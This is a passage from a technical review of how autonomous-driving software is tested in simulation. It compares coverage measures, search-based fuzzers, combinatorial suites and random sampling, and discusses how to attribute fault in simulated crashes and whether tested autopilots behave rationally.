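| Random sampling | 0.073 | 89 | 0.272 | 10 |
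| OMOPSO | 0.106 | 57 | 0.451 | 5 |
| NSGA-II with a reward for variety | 0.153 | 137 | 0.313 | 69 |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 429 | 0.438 | 111 |

Under the broad definition, NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random sampling but covered the failing region much less well because its failures were clustered. Rewarding variety helped but did not close the gap. Under the strict definition, the difference between NSGA-II and random sampling was no longer statistically significant.

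Random sampling had favourable conditions in this experiment because 3.6% of the grid failed, so 2,000 random runs will find dozens of failures. If only one scenario in a million failed, those runs would almost certainly find none, and a search that found a single cluster would be far more useful. The measure is also impractical for problems with more parameters. With six parameters instead of three, a grid of the same resolution would have 244 million points and take about 77 years to run at the same speed.

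Other comparisons count types of failure instead. *Dynasto* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with a search over starting conditions, grouped roughly 200 distinct failures per tested system into about 12 clusters of similar ones. Choosing the starting conditions with a genetic algorithm produced slightly more clusters than choosing them at random, but the difference was not significant. Percentages need more caution than counts. *SimFusion* (2026), for instance, reports an average failure coverage of 94%. If the denominator of such a figure includes only failures that the compared methods found, a failing region that they all missed does not lower it.

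### Feature maps

A feature map sorts runs by what happened in them. The tester picks a few features that people can interpret and divides each into bands. For driving, the tester might use five bands for the ego vehicle's speed at the most dangerous moment and four for the direction of the nearest road user, which gives 20 cells. The search takes a scenario from the map, changes it, simulates the new version and measures its features. It puts the new scenario in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a less dangerous scenario.

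This is called illumination search. It produces a readable overview and keeps one kind of near-crash from filling the results. The number of filled cells also measures coverage. Optimisation does not necessarily improve this coverage. According to Sorokin and colleagues, an earlier study by Feldt and Poulding found that random testing filled a feature map about as well as purely optimisation-driven methods.

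A filled map means that each listed type of behaviour occurred at least once. A cell can contain thousands of different scenarios, but the map holds only one of them, and others may still fail even if that one passed. Sorokin and colleagues also object that feature coverage does not show how much of the parameter space the search explored or what share of the actual failures it found. An empty cell may mean that the combination is physically impossible or that the search did not reach it. As with an input model, anything left out of the map's definition does not lower the coverage.

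### Failure rates and covered combinations

The t-way guarantee concerns the inputs, so it holds whether the system passes or fails. The 3/n bound depends on the system's behaviour, and a single failure in n runs raises it to about 4.7/n.

The ten-parameter example from the section on combinatorial tests shows how the two claims differ. With five values per parameter, 48 tests cover all pairs. If the system passes all 48, the tester cannot calculate a failure rate, because an algorithm chose the tests to cover the pairs instead of drawing them independently. If the tester draws 1,000 tests at random, with all values equally likely, and the system passes them all, the tester can bound the failure rate at 0.3%. These tests will almost certainly include every pair, but they will miss about five of the 15,000 value triples on average, while IPOG covers every triple with 308 tests.

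The gap widens when the random tests follow real traffic. If one journey in 1,000 involves ice and one in 100 involves a cyclist at the critical moment, and the two are independent, they coincide about once in 100,000 journeys. A random sample of 1,000 journeys has a 1% chance of including that pair, whereas a pairwise suite always includes it. The sample can therefore show a low failure rate even if the system always hits cyclists on ice. The pairwise suite would expose that fault, but it could not show how often it would cause a collision on the road.

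Part-X instead estimates the volume of the parameter space in which the system fails. This estimate equals a failure probability only if every point in the space is equally likely. A tester can expect more crashes from a small failing region in everyday traffic than from a large one at speeds and gaps that hardly ever occur.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues similarly distinguish statistical evaluation over many scenarios, which the car industry favours, from the analysis of short critical scenarios to find causes and responsibility. Either approach can support conclusions about scenarios that nobody ran only with assumptions that its own tests cannot justify. A statistical bound relies on the sampling distribution matching the traffic the vehicle will meet, while a t-way suite relies on no fault depending on more than t parameters and on each listed value representing all its neighbours.

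## Which failures count, and what a pass implies for other scenarios

Coverage figures and failure rates are useful only if the verdicts behind them are right. Li, Joseph Sifakis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong verdict. A false rejection is a failure counted against the ego vehicle in a situation that it could not have handled or did not cause. A false acceptance is a pass in a situation that did not require the ego vehicle to react correctly. The group also found that five of the eight autopilots it tested sometimes failed a scenario that was easier than one they had passed.

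### Passes that required no reaction

An autopilot that ignores all other traffic can pass many tests. Suppose the ego vehicle starts 100 metres before the point where its road merges into a main road, and another car approaches on the main road at the same constant speed. With a danger zone extending 5 metres to either side of the merge point, the cars can collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. If the tester starts the other car at a random distance of up to 200 metres from the merge point, the autopilot will pass about 90% of the tests.

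Li and colleagues call a scenario irrelevant if the ego vehicle can satisfy the tested property without changing its speed. They object to counting incidents per mile for a similar reason, since a car can follow others along a highway for hours without a conflict. This objection is weaker when the rate is compared with that of human drivers in the same areas, as in Waymo's figures, because those drivers also cover many uneventful miles.

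A driving system can also pass safety tests by being too cautious. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) reports 381 lane-change tests of the open-source system Autoware. The car never changed lanes, so the tests found no safety defects.

### Crashes that other vehicles caused

Search-based tools are prone to false rejection because they usually score scenarios by how dangerous they are, whatever the cause. For *DiaVio* (2024), Lu, Tian and colleagues generated 192 violations with AV-Fuzzer, whose genetic algorithm controls the other cars, and 19 with DriveFuzz. Two of the researchers then spent three days working out by hand who was at fault in each. Li and colleagues cite *DiaVio* for their figure that other vehicles caused 151 of the 192 AV-Fuzzer accidents. Their figure for DriveFuzz, 10 of 31, comes from separate runs in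 *TM-Fuzzer*, a 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues.

The table adds three other results that Li and colleagues collected.

| How the traffic was generated | Accidents | Not attributable to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, constant speeds | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 256–290 | 5.9–36.7% |

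The CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark, ranks autopilots by a score that wrongly penalizes them even for crashes the ego vehicle could not have avoided. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each incident, which is 0.6 for any collision with another vehicle. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, found that in five of the benchmark's ten types of staged hazard, other road users break the rules or the traffic control is abnormal. In one of them, cross traffic runs a red light.

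Duplicates can inflate counts as well. DoppelTest, another search-based tool, generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in an accident. According to Li and colleagues, only four of the 52 were distinct, and the other 48 differed from them only in objects that should not have affected the ego vehicle's driving. They cite their own 2024 study for this count, but its preprint does not list DoppelTest among its references, so the basis of the count is hard to check.

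These audits reduce the headline numbers, but the tools remain useful. AV-Fuzzer still found 41 accidents that other vehicles did not cause. An audit based only on legal fault may also discard evidence of real weaknesses, because a crash that another driver causes can still be physically avoidable. If a car runs a red light in plain view and the ego vehicle has ample room to stop, a competent autopilot should brake.

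### How search-based tools can respond

Testers can exclude impossible scenarios before running them. In the cut-in example, a simple limit on required deceleration would remove the case that needed almost 17 m/s². For more complex traffic, one method that Li and colleagues describe starts with a scenario in which a safe response exists and adds vehicles that block it. A constraint solver then checks that another safe response remains.

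In a similar check, the tester runs the scenario with a trusted reference controller and counts a crash against the ego vehicle only if that controller avoids it. A successful run proves that the crash was avoidable, at least in the simulator. But if the reference controller also crashes, a better one might still have succeeded. The method therefore reduces false rejections but discards some of the hardest valid tests. Li and colleagues add that computing a safe response can be as complex as designing an autopilot.

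The third option is to use traffic that follows the rules. In DoppelTest, every vehicle runs the driving software under test, so at least one copy of the software is responsible for any violation. This mostly solves the attribution problem, but because all the drivers have the same habits, the tests cannot show how the software handles a driver who behaves differently. DoppelTest also starts all vehicles from rest, which helps keep the scenarios manageable but does not guarantee that they include the most critical ones.

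Tools can also assign fault after the run. Lu and colleagues trained a language model on US accident reports and had it diagnose all 211 simulated violations. The model took two hours and correctly identified the responsible party in 93.84% of cases (13 errors). For comparison, always blaming the other vehicle would have been right for 79% of the AV-Fuzzer accidents. On real accident reports, the model's accuracy was 87%.

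Removing duplicates requires a definition of "the same failure". Lu and colleagues sort crashes into six categories, such as rear-end and frontal collisions, but two unrelated software faults can both cause rear-end collisions. Comparing input parameters instead would treat DoppelTest's 48 repeated accidents as different failures. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises existing methods for considering the variety of scenarios, driving actions and violations separately, which leaves some critical scenarios untested.

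### Traffic rules as oracles

A collision oracle passes a car that runs a red light at an empty junction. A formal traffic-rule oracle can detect the violation with a condition such as

G((light is red ∧ ego vehicle is before the line) → X(ego vehicle is before the line))

The arrow means "implies", so the formula means that whenever the light is red and the ego vehicle has not crossed the stop line, the vehicle must still be behind the line at the next moment. A program can check this at every time step. LawBreaker, which *ACAV* (2024) lists among fuzzing-based tools, tests driving systems against traffic laws written in temporal logic.

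*VioHawk* (2024) represents traffic rules as areas on the map. At each moment it marks some areas as hazardous, such as the junction while the light is red, and searches for scenarios that imply a violation. The car's distance from an area can be measured, so a search can use it as a graded score even though the rule itself is either broken or not.

Priority rules are much harder to check than red lights. To decide whether a car has given way, the oracle must know which lanes conflict, which vehicle has priority and when each vehicle will arrive. Simulators such as CARLA often do not provide this information through their programming interfaces. Li and colleagues found that most test methods either ignore traffic rules or check only simple ones. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Facilitating Logical Flaw Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems Through LLM-Empowered Oracle Generation*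 that reliable automated ways to build such oracles are still lacking, and they propose using language models to write them.

The wording of a rule can also determine the result. In the 2024 study, one rule prohibited two vehicles from being in an intersection's critical zone at the same time, and another prohibited the ego vehicle from stopping there. The zone covered 24 metres of the ego vehicle's route. Of 3,622 tests at intersections with yield signs, 1,819 revealed a defect, but only 221 of those involved crashes. The rest violated the zone rules, and some of these violations may have involved little danger.

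### The most critical merge that is still safe

For a few simple conflicts, Li and colleagues calculate the limit of what the ego vehicle can handle. They choose situations in which it must give way, so the other vehicles' movements can be fixed in advance as long as they obey the traffic rules. In a merge, one car approaches on the main road and another is stopped beyond the merge point, in the lane the ego vehicle will enter.

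One test is more critical than another if every response that is safe in the first is also safe in the second. A response that works when the arriving car drives at the speed limit v_l also works when that car is slower. Likewise, if the ego vehicle can stop behind a stationary car, it can avoid a moving one in the same position. The most critical merge therefore has an arriving car at the speed limit and a stationary car in front, which leaves only the distances to choose.

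The ego vehicle starts at distance x_e from the merge point with speed v_e. The arriving car is x_a before that point and the front car x_f beyond it. Three functions describe what the ego vehicle can do:

- B(v) is the distance it needs to stop from speed v.
- TA(x, v) is the time it needs to cover distance x while accelerating from speed v.
- VA(x, v) is the speed it has then reached.

To be able to wait, the ego vehicle must still have room to stop before the merge point:

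B(v_e) ≤ x_e

The paper prints this condition reversed in one place, which would describe a car that can no longer stop in time. To go first safely, the ego vehicle must reach the merge point before the arriving car and then be able to stop behind the front car:

TA(x_e, v_e) · v_l ≤ x_a

B(VA(x_e, v_e)) ≤ x_f

The most critical safe merge is the one in which both of these hold with equality. For example, suppose the ego vehicle starts 12 metres from the merge point at 5 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the speed limit on the main road is 15 m/s.

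- Stopping distance at the start: 5² / (2 × 4) = 3.1 m, so the car can still wait.
- Speed at the merge point: √(5² + 2 × 2 × 12) = 8.54 m/s.
- Time to the merge point: (8.54 − 5) / 2 = 1.77 s.
- Smallest safe distance of the arriving car: 1.77 × 15 = 26.6 m.
- Smallest safe distance of the front car: 8.54² / (2 × 4) = 9.1 m.

At constant speed, the ego vehicle would reach the merge point in 12 / 5 = 2.4 seconds, during which the arriving car covers 36 metres. If the arriving car is at least 36 metres away, the ego vehicle can go first without reacting, so a pass means little. The ego vehicle has to accelerate to go first only when that distance is between 26.6 and 36 metres. If a tester chose the distance at random between 0 and 320 metres, only about 3% of the tests would fall in that range.

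The calculation treats cars as points. At 26.6 metres, both cars reach the merge point at the same time, with the arriving car travelling 6.5 m/s faster. Real cars would collide unless the arriving car had already braked. The group's two earlier studies avoid this by adding the arriving car's full stopping distance, B(v_l), to the limit for merges, and they used this larger limit in their experiments. If the arriving car also brakes at 4 m/s², this adds 28.1 metres, so the limit rises to 54.7 metres and the distance from which no reaction is necessary rises to 64.1 metres. The larger limit is cautious, because the arriving car rarely has to stop completely.

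The three functions also depend on the autopilot under test. For autopilots without explicit acceleration rules, the group measured the stopping distance by placing an obstacle farther away each time until the car stopped in time. An autopilot that brakes weakly therefore gets a longer stopping distance and easier tests.

### Autopilots that pass a hard test and fail an easier one

Li and colleagues call a driving system rational if passing a critical test implies that it passes every less critical one. If a system had this property, a tester could check the merge at its limit and infer the result for all larger distances. They examined rationality in four modular autopilots (Apollo, Autoware and the ones built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators) and four end-to-end systems (Interfuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive). The scenarios were merges, lane changes, intersections with yield signs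 and intersections with traffic lights.

The modular autopilots alone went through 14,506 tests. The program varied the distances of the arriving and front cars from 0 to 320 metres in 40-metre steps, then added tests wherever the autopilot switched from waiting to going first.

Where the table gives a single percentage, it is the share of tests with what the group calls a transition safety failure, which typically occurs when an autopilot goes first without enough room. The percentage labeled "easier" is the share of tests that an autopilot failed even though it had passed a more critical one.

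| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Yield signs | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 29.4%; easier 3.9% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | never proceeds | 38.8% | 16.7% |
| CARLA | 9.0% | 17.5%; never proceeds from 2 of 4 starts | 47.5% | never proceeds from 2 of 4 starts |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | always unsafe |
| Interfuser | 5.1%; easier 1.7% | 12.5%; easier 3.8% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
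| MILE | 9.5% | never proceeds | 60.3% | 16.0%; easier 7.3% |
| Transfuser | 6.8%; easier 4.2% | never proceeds | 71.5% | never proceeds |
| LMDrive | 2.5%; easier 4.9% | never proceeds | always fails | always fails |

Autoware failed 329 of the 849 yield-sign tests in Li and colleagues' 2024 study, or 38.8%. The study gives the failure rate as 61.2%, but that is the share of tests Autoware passed.

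Failures at the switch from caution to progress are the most common, with a maximum of 71.5% for Transfuser at yield signs. By design, the program concentrated its tests around this switch, so the percentages depend on how it placed them and do not estimate how often Transfuser would fail at such intersections on the road. The category also includes cases where the car correctly decided to wait but did so inside the intersection, which account for 270 of LGSVL's 558 failures at yield signs.

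Failures on easier cases are rarer but a bigger problem for testing, because a tester who assumes that passing the critical cases means passing easier ones will miss them. All four end-to-end systems had such failures in at least one scenario type, at rates from 1.7% to 7.3%. Among the modular autopilots, only Apollo did, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

Li and colleagues also found irrational overcaution, in which an autopilot goes first in a hard case but waits in an easier one. It occurred in 12.7% of Apollo's merge tests. At a starting speed of 15 m/s, Apollo usually merged first when the arriving car was 65 to 80 metres from the merge point, but waited when that car was 90 to 150 metres away. The 2024 study explains that Apollo also drove the arriving car, which stopped and let the ego vehicle in when it started closer, but had time to shift sideways within its lane and pass when it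 started further away.

The theory assumes that the arriving car drives at a constant speed, but in the experiment that car also ran Apollo and reacted. A greater distance changed its behaviour, so the test was not simply an easier version of the same situation. The inconsistency arose from the interaction between the two copies of Apollo, and it does not prove that the merging copy made irrational decisions.

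In one test, LMDrive merged ahead of a car arriving 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second car behind the first, 45 metres from the merge point, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second car should have made no difference to a vehicle merging ahead of the first. Earlier work by the same group also found autopilots that passed a test but failed it after the testers rotated the whole arrangement on the map.

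### Starting again from the middle of a run

An autopilot is determinate if, when restarted from any state in a run, it continues as it did the first time. One successful run would then imply that the autopilot also succeeds from every later starting point in that run. This differs from determinism, which means that the same test always produces the same run. The 2024 study made its four autopilots deterministic by fixing random values and changing how their modules were scheduled, so random variation between runs does not explain their results.

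When a car brakes from 20 m/s, the distance it travels after slowing to 15 m/s should match its stopping distance in a test that starts at 15 m/s. The two distances differed for three autopilots.

| Autopilot | Distance from 15 m/s to a stop, when braking began at 20 m/s | Distance to a stop when the test starts at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 20.4 m | 31.7 m |
| Autoware | 23.6 m | 29.8 m |
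| CARLA | 13.8 m | 15.8 m |

The gap grew at higher speeds. Apollo needed 26 metres more to brake when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it reached that speed while braking from 30 m/s. Of the eight autopilots, only LGSVL's was determinate in braking, and none was determinate in acceleration. In one test, CARLA's autopilot started at 5 m/s and crossed an intersection safely ahead of an arriving car. Li and colleagues then started a new test from the state it had reached 2.7 metres into that run, when it was moving at 6.3 m/s. This time it accelerated less and hit the car.

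This result arises partly because the tests describe a state by position and speed, which don't show whether the car is already braking. Apollo's braking force builds up gradually, so a car already braking at 15 m/s differs from one at the same speed that has yet to begin. If the test also restored the current deceleration, the two runs might agree. This may be practical for conventional software, but a neural network with memory carries many internal values from one moment to the next, and a tester would have to restore those too.

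If both properties held, far fewer tests would be needed. Rationality would remove the need to vary the two distances beyond their limits, and determinacy would remove the need to restart from every point along the approach. Tests at a few starting speeds could then cover the speeds between them, as long as starting faster never makes the car arrive later or at a lower speed, and braking is similarly consistent. In the merge example, a start at 3 m/s gives limits of 34.1 metres for the arriving car and 7.1 metres for the front car. The larger limit for each car across the tests at 3 and 5 m/s should then be safe for the whole range, so a rational car starting at any speed in it should merge safely if the arriving car is at least 34.1 metres away and the front car at least 9.1 metres away.

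### What the results mean for other test methods

The argument applies to any method that infers the result of one scenario from another. A t-way suite uses one value to represent its neighbours, and VIVAS used a single set of speeds and distances for each abstract scenario. Part-X assumes that its score varies smoothly within a region. Testers also extrapolate if they conclude that a system is safe because it passed the most dangerous scenarios a search could find. The formal model behind a test suite does not justify these inferences, because they depend on an assumption about the autopilot's behaviour.

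Some conclusions still hold because they do not depend on inferring one scenario's result from another's. A t-way suite contains the combinations it lists, a crash that a search finds is still a crash, and the 3/n bound still applies. Eder and colleagues could justify extrapolating from their train controller's tests because static analysis could confirm which conditions the controller's code used.

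The experiments show that testers cannot take rationality for granted, since a single clear counterexample is enough to establish this. They are much weaker evidence of how often rationality fails in commercial vehicles. Each scenario type involves a single conflict between cars and leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and roundabouts. The end-to-end systems had top speeds of only 4 to 6.5 m/s (14 to 23 km/h), and the group tried only two starting states for several results. All eight autopilots were open systems, some of them research prototypes, and Li and colleagues accept in the 2024 study that industrial ones may be more trustworthy.

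The group recommends designing autopilots to be rational and determinate, and in the 2024 study it argued for limiting machine learning to perception, which would rule out end-to-end driving. A less drastic response is to test the assumption by running several easier variants of each critical scenario the system passes. If it fails one, either the system has a fault or the variant differs from the original scenario in a way the model left out, as with the arriving car in Apollo's merges.

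## Experiments that compare the two approaches directly

Few experiments have tested the same driving system with both model-derived tests and search. Results from ordinary software don't show clearly which works better. Klück and colleagues cite one study in which combinatorial testing detected failures better than random testing in 98% of 1,683 cases, and another in which search could handle large families of configurable programs but combinatorial tools could not. Their own experiment on emergency braking is the fullest comparison for driving.

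### Two braking systems and one input model

Klück and colleagues tested two prototypes of automatic emergency braking, AEB1 and AEB2, which differ in setup and calibration. All tests came from the input model described in the section on combinatorial tests, with the same values and constraints. The pairwise suite needed 978 tests, so they gave random testing and the search the same budget.

For random testing, a program picked a value for each parameter, discarded combinations that broke a constraint, and continued until it had 978 tests. The search used a genetic algorithm that started with 40 random scenarios, ran for five generations, and scored scenarios by TTC. It filled each new generation by repeatedly drawing three scenarios and keeping the most dangerous one. Crossover then swapped whole road users between scenarios, such as a pedestrian with its speed and position. Each set of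 tests combined six such searches and contained 897 to 1,024 tests.

Klück and colleagues repeated random testing and search ten times on each system, but ran only one combinatorial suite for pairs and one for triples. The shares of failing tests below pool the ten sets, and the coverage figures for search and random testing are averages.

| Method | Tests | Failing, AEB1 | Failing, AEB2 | Pairs covered | Triples covered |
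|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | about 1,000 per set | 19.9% | 42.1% | 75% | 30% |
| Random | 978 per set | 4.0% | 3.5% | 80% | 34% |
| Pairs suite | 978 | 3.7% | 7.9% | 100% | 42% |
| Triples suite | 21,418 | 8.6% | 8.9% | 100% | 100% |

Search was the most effective way to produce failures. On both systems, even the search set with the fewest failures had about twice the share of failing tests as the random set with the most. But that share varied widely between search sets, from 11% to 71% on AEB2. Search also covered slightly fewer combinations than random testing because it kept returning to similar scenarios.

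### Which crashes each method found

The study distinguishes five types of crash. The ego vehicle can run into the car ahead, or it can hit either of two pedestrians in a frontal or side collision. The triples suite found all five types in both systems. The pairs suite found all five in AEB2 but missed the crash into the car ahead in AEB1. The search sets found an average of 3.3 types in AEB1 and 3.4 in AEB2, compared with 2.8 and 3.1 for the random sets.

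The methods differ in how often they produced the rarer types of crash. The table gives the number of tests that ended in each type, with the ten sets added together for search and random testing.

| Rare crash | Search (9,957 tests on AEB1, 9,417 on AEB2) | Random (9,780) | Pairs suite (978) | Triples suite (21,418) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB1: car ahead | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| AEB1: second pedestrian, frontal | 9 | 8 | 4 | 159 |
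| AEB1: second pedestrian, side | 16 | 2 | 2 | 87 |
| AEB2: second pedestrian, frontal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 286 |
| AEB2: second pedestrian, side | 42 | 1 | 4 | 38 |

For the crash into the car ahead in AEB1, the triples suite did no better per test than random selection. Both found it about once in 10,000 tests, while search found it once in 2,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, a suite of 978 tests will miss the crash about nine times out of ten, so the pairs suite's failure to find it is unsurprising. Klück and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they write that the triples suite is certain to cover every crash type. The guarantee applies only to combinations of three values, and the study did not determine which values caused the two crashes, so the suite would have found them by chance if they depended on more than three.

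In AEB2, 1.3% of the tests in the triples suite ended in a frontal collision with the second pedestrian. At the same rate, the random tests would have produced about 130 such crashes, but they produced none. A larger budget therefore cannot explain the whole difference, and the suite must also have contained a different mix of scenes. A likely reason is that a covering suite has to include every allowed combination of the second pedestrian's speed, position and direction, so many of its scenes contain that pedestrian.

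The pairs suite's single detection of this crash is limited evidence, because many different suites cover all pairs and another one might have missed it. Repeating the experiment with several pairs suites would have shown how often they miss the crash.

### Why the search kept finding the same crashes

In AEB1, 98% of the crashes the search found involved the first pedestrian, who enters the road from the right. Parked cars can hide this pedestrian, who may also step out from outside the radar's field of view. The second pedestrian comes from the left and has to cross the oncoming lane first, so the system has more time to detect the danger and brake.

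The easy crashes dominate from the start. With a failing share of 4%, the 40 random scenarios that begin a search contain one or two crashes on average, and in AEB1 these almost always involve the first pedestrian. Selection then multiplies them. If 4% of a generation crash, the probability that a draw of three scenarios includes at least one crash is

1 − (1 − 0.04)³ = 11.5%

Since the algorithm keeps the most dangerous of the three, the share of crashes rises to 11.5%. By the same formula, it reaches 31% after a second round of selection and 67% after a third. Crossover and mutation slow this growth by breaking up some of the dangerous combinations, but later scenarios still resemble the few that crashed first.

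The score does not reward the search for finding different failures. Since TTC cannot rank crashes, a tenth collision with the first pedestrian counts as much as the first collision with the second, and a near miss with the second counts for less than either. The effect is clear in AEB2, where crashes into the car ahead made up 52% of the failures found by random testing and 81% of those found by the search.

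Each set already combined six searches, each started afresh, so a single search of the same total length might have been even narrower.

### How fair the comparison was

Klück and colleagues call a completely fair comparison impossible because the methods work so differently. Using the same input model for both removed one source of bias. The search benefited from the model's constraints and carefully chosen ranges, but it could use only the listed values, so it lost one of its usual strengths, the ability to adjust a speed or a gap in small steps. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing tests from a model and provides little evidence about how search performs without one.

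Test budget matters most when judging the triples suite, which had 22 times as many tests as a single search set. On AEB1, the ten search sets together also found all five crash types, with less than half as many tests as the triples suite. On AEB2, the pooled search sets missed one crash type that the triples suite found, so the case for triples depends on that crash type.

The study also used a plain genetic algorithm, with settings taken from initial trial runs. It did not test multi-objective search or methods that reward variety, so its results don't show how well AV-Fuzzer or MOSAT would perform.

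Other limits affect all the methods equally. The experiment covered two prototypes, the model left out the road layout, and nobody compared the simulator's results with real driving. The five types describe what the car hit, so they may not correspond one-to-one with software defects. The oracle treated every collision as a failure of the braking system, and the study reports no check of whether harder or earlier braking could have prevented each one.

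Klück and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other, with combinatorial suites finding more types of crash and search finding crashes more often. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues overstate this result in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, where they cite it as showing that combinatorial generation detects faults more effectively than optimisation.

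Birkemeyer and colleagues compared fixed and random parameter values on 50 faulty versions they had created of an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. One pairwise suite of 80 scenarios used a fixed value, chosen by experts, for each range of speeds, distances and other parameters. Another suite of 80 covered the same pairs of ranges but drew a random value within each range, and it detected significantly more of the faulty versions. Just 30 scenarios with values drawn from the full range of each parameter did about as well as the 80 with fixed values. Some of the weakness of a combinatorial suite may therefore come from how testers choose the values, and random sampling within the ranges is an easy way to improve it.

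### Situation coverage against random generation

A series of experiments at the University of York examined the narrower question of whether covering a model finds more faults than choosing tests at random. The experiments used situation coverage, the proportion of all possible situations that a set of tests includes. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae introduced this measure for autonomous robots in *Situation coverage* (2015). A situation here is a starting state with rules for how the world develops from it, so other road users can react during the run.

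Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, built a simple simulated world of straight roads, T-junctions, parked cars and moving traffic, in which a car had to find its way to a target. They described each map by three distances:

- from the car's starting point to the target
- from the target to the nearest obstacle
- from the target to the previous junction

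Dividing each distance into six levels gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. The program generated maps at random but simulated a map only if its cell was still empty. Random testing simulated every map and had the same computing time.

Hawkins and Alexander introduced seven faults into the car's software, one at a time. One fault, for example, halved the range at which the car could detect road markings. The table shows averages over five repeats.

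| | Guided by situation coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells covered | 80% | 36% |
| Faults revealed per map, of seven | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | 27% | 20% |

Both methods found all seven faults, so situation coverage had only a very slight advantage. That advantage may come from longer routes rather than from variety. One of the three distances required the coverage-guided maps to have longer routes, which give a fault more opportunities to cause an accident. The largest gains were for two faults that appear only when the car overtakes, which happens more often on a long drive. Random testing also ran more maps in the same time. Multiplying maps by faults per map gives about 980 detections for random testing and 860 for situation coverage, although detecting the same fault again adds little.

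Across further test sets with coverage between 38% and 68%, coverage explained only 17% of the variation in how many runs revealed a fault (r² = 0.168). However, about a third of runs had an accident even without a planted fault, so Hawkins and Alexander had to use faults that were easy to detect despite these accidents. They expected situation coverage to help more with mature software, whose remaining faults depend on several conditions at once.

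Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, moved the comparison to the CARLA simulator. At a T-junction, the ego vehicle met one other car in one of 12 arrangements of routes, under varying rain, fog, road friction and other conditions. The ego vehicle used a neural network to detect the other car in camera images and braked if that car was too close. Each method generated 100 runs, and Tahir and Alexander repeated them with each of three faults planted in the detection settings.

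| Planted fault | Crashes, situation coverage | Crashes, random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Detection needs 95% confidence | 58 | 69 |
| Car reacts only to objects near the centre of the image | 51 | 54 |
| Car reacts only at very short distance | 37 | 40 |

Random generation produced more crashes with every fault, although with 100 runs each the differences could be chance. The program was unlikely to have a large advantage over random generation anyway, because it only counted how often it had used each value of each parameter and favoured the less frequent ones, without tracking combinations. Twelve arrangements and eight conditions with six levels each form about 20 million combinations, but 100 random runs will almost certainly include every individual value too, so the two methods differed mainly in how evenly they used the values.

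Tahir and Alexander see this even coverage as an advantage. Random generation produced some arrangements so rarely that their failure rates reached 100%, whereas even coverage bases each rate on a similar number of runs. This makes it easier to compare arrangements and find the difficult ones, even if the total number of failures does not rise. The rates are still rough because each arrangement averaged only about eight runs.

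The planted faults in that study were large, so Proma and Alexander (2023) repeated it with smaller ones in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, expecting situation coverage to do better. For example, they raised the required confidence from its normal 70% to 80% instead of 95%. They again found no advantage over random generation. With one fault in place, the coverage-guided runs produced 27 crashes, fewer than without any fault. A planted fault should not make the car safer, so random variation in this setup is large enough to hide small differences between the methods.

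The three studies show that higher coverage does not by itself mean more faults found. Their models were coarse, with few relevant parameters, and their driving software was immature and crashed often. Both conditions favour random testing. None of the studies included a search guided by how dangerous the scenarios were.

### Tool competitions

Software-testing workshops have run competitions in which tools generate tests for the same driving software. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports on one with six entrants. Each tool had three hours per run to generate roads on which a car would leave its lane. The roads were flat, with sunny weather and no other traffic.

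The tools tested two lane-keeping systems. BeamNG.AI, which comes with the simulator, receives the shape of the whole road in advance and drove at up to 70 km/h. DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images, drove at up to 25 km/h.

The organisers ranked the tools by the variety of failures they found. They used a feature map with four features, two describing the road (such as its sharpest curve) and two describing how the car drove on it. They divided each feature into ten intervals, which gave 10,000 cells. A tool's score for a run was the number of cells it filled with failures, divided by the number that all tools filled in all their runs. Its final score was the sum of its average scores for the two driving systems.

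| Tool | How it generates roads | Failures per run, BeamNG.AI | Failures per run, DAVE-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | Combinatorial model | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | Generative neural network | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | State machine, explored by search | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | Multi-objective search | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.040 |
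| Spirale | Search | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

CRAG, the winner, is combinatorial, and its model's parameters determine the lengths and curvatures of road segments. Unlike the combinatorial suites in the braking study, it found both the most failures and the most varied ones. This comparison is also fairer in one respect, because the time limit includes the time a tool spends computing its tests.

EvoMBT came fourth in the competition. *EvoMBT at the SBFT 2023 Tool Competition* (Ferdous, Hung and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a model-based generator that uses search algorithms to derive tests from a state machine, which here represents road configurations. Every road it produced was valid, meaning that it did not cross itself, turn too sharply or leave the map. No other tool achieved this, and almost half of WOGAN's roads were invalid. EvoMBT was still not competitive with CRAG or RIGAA.

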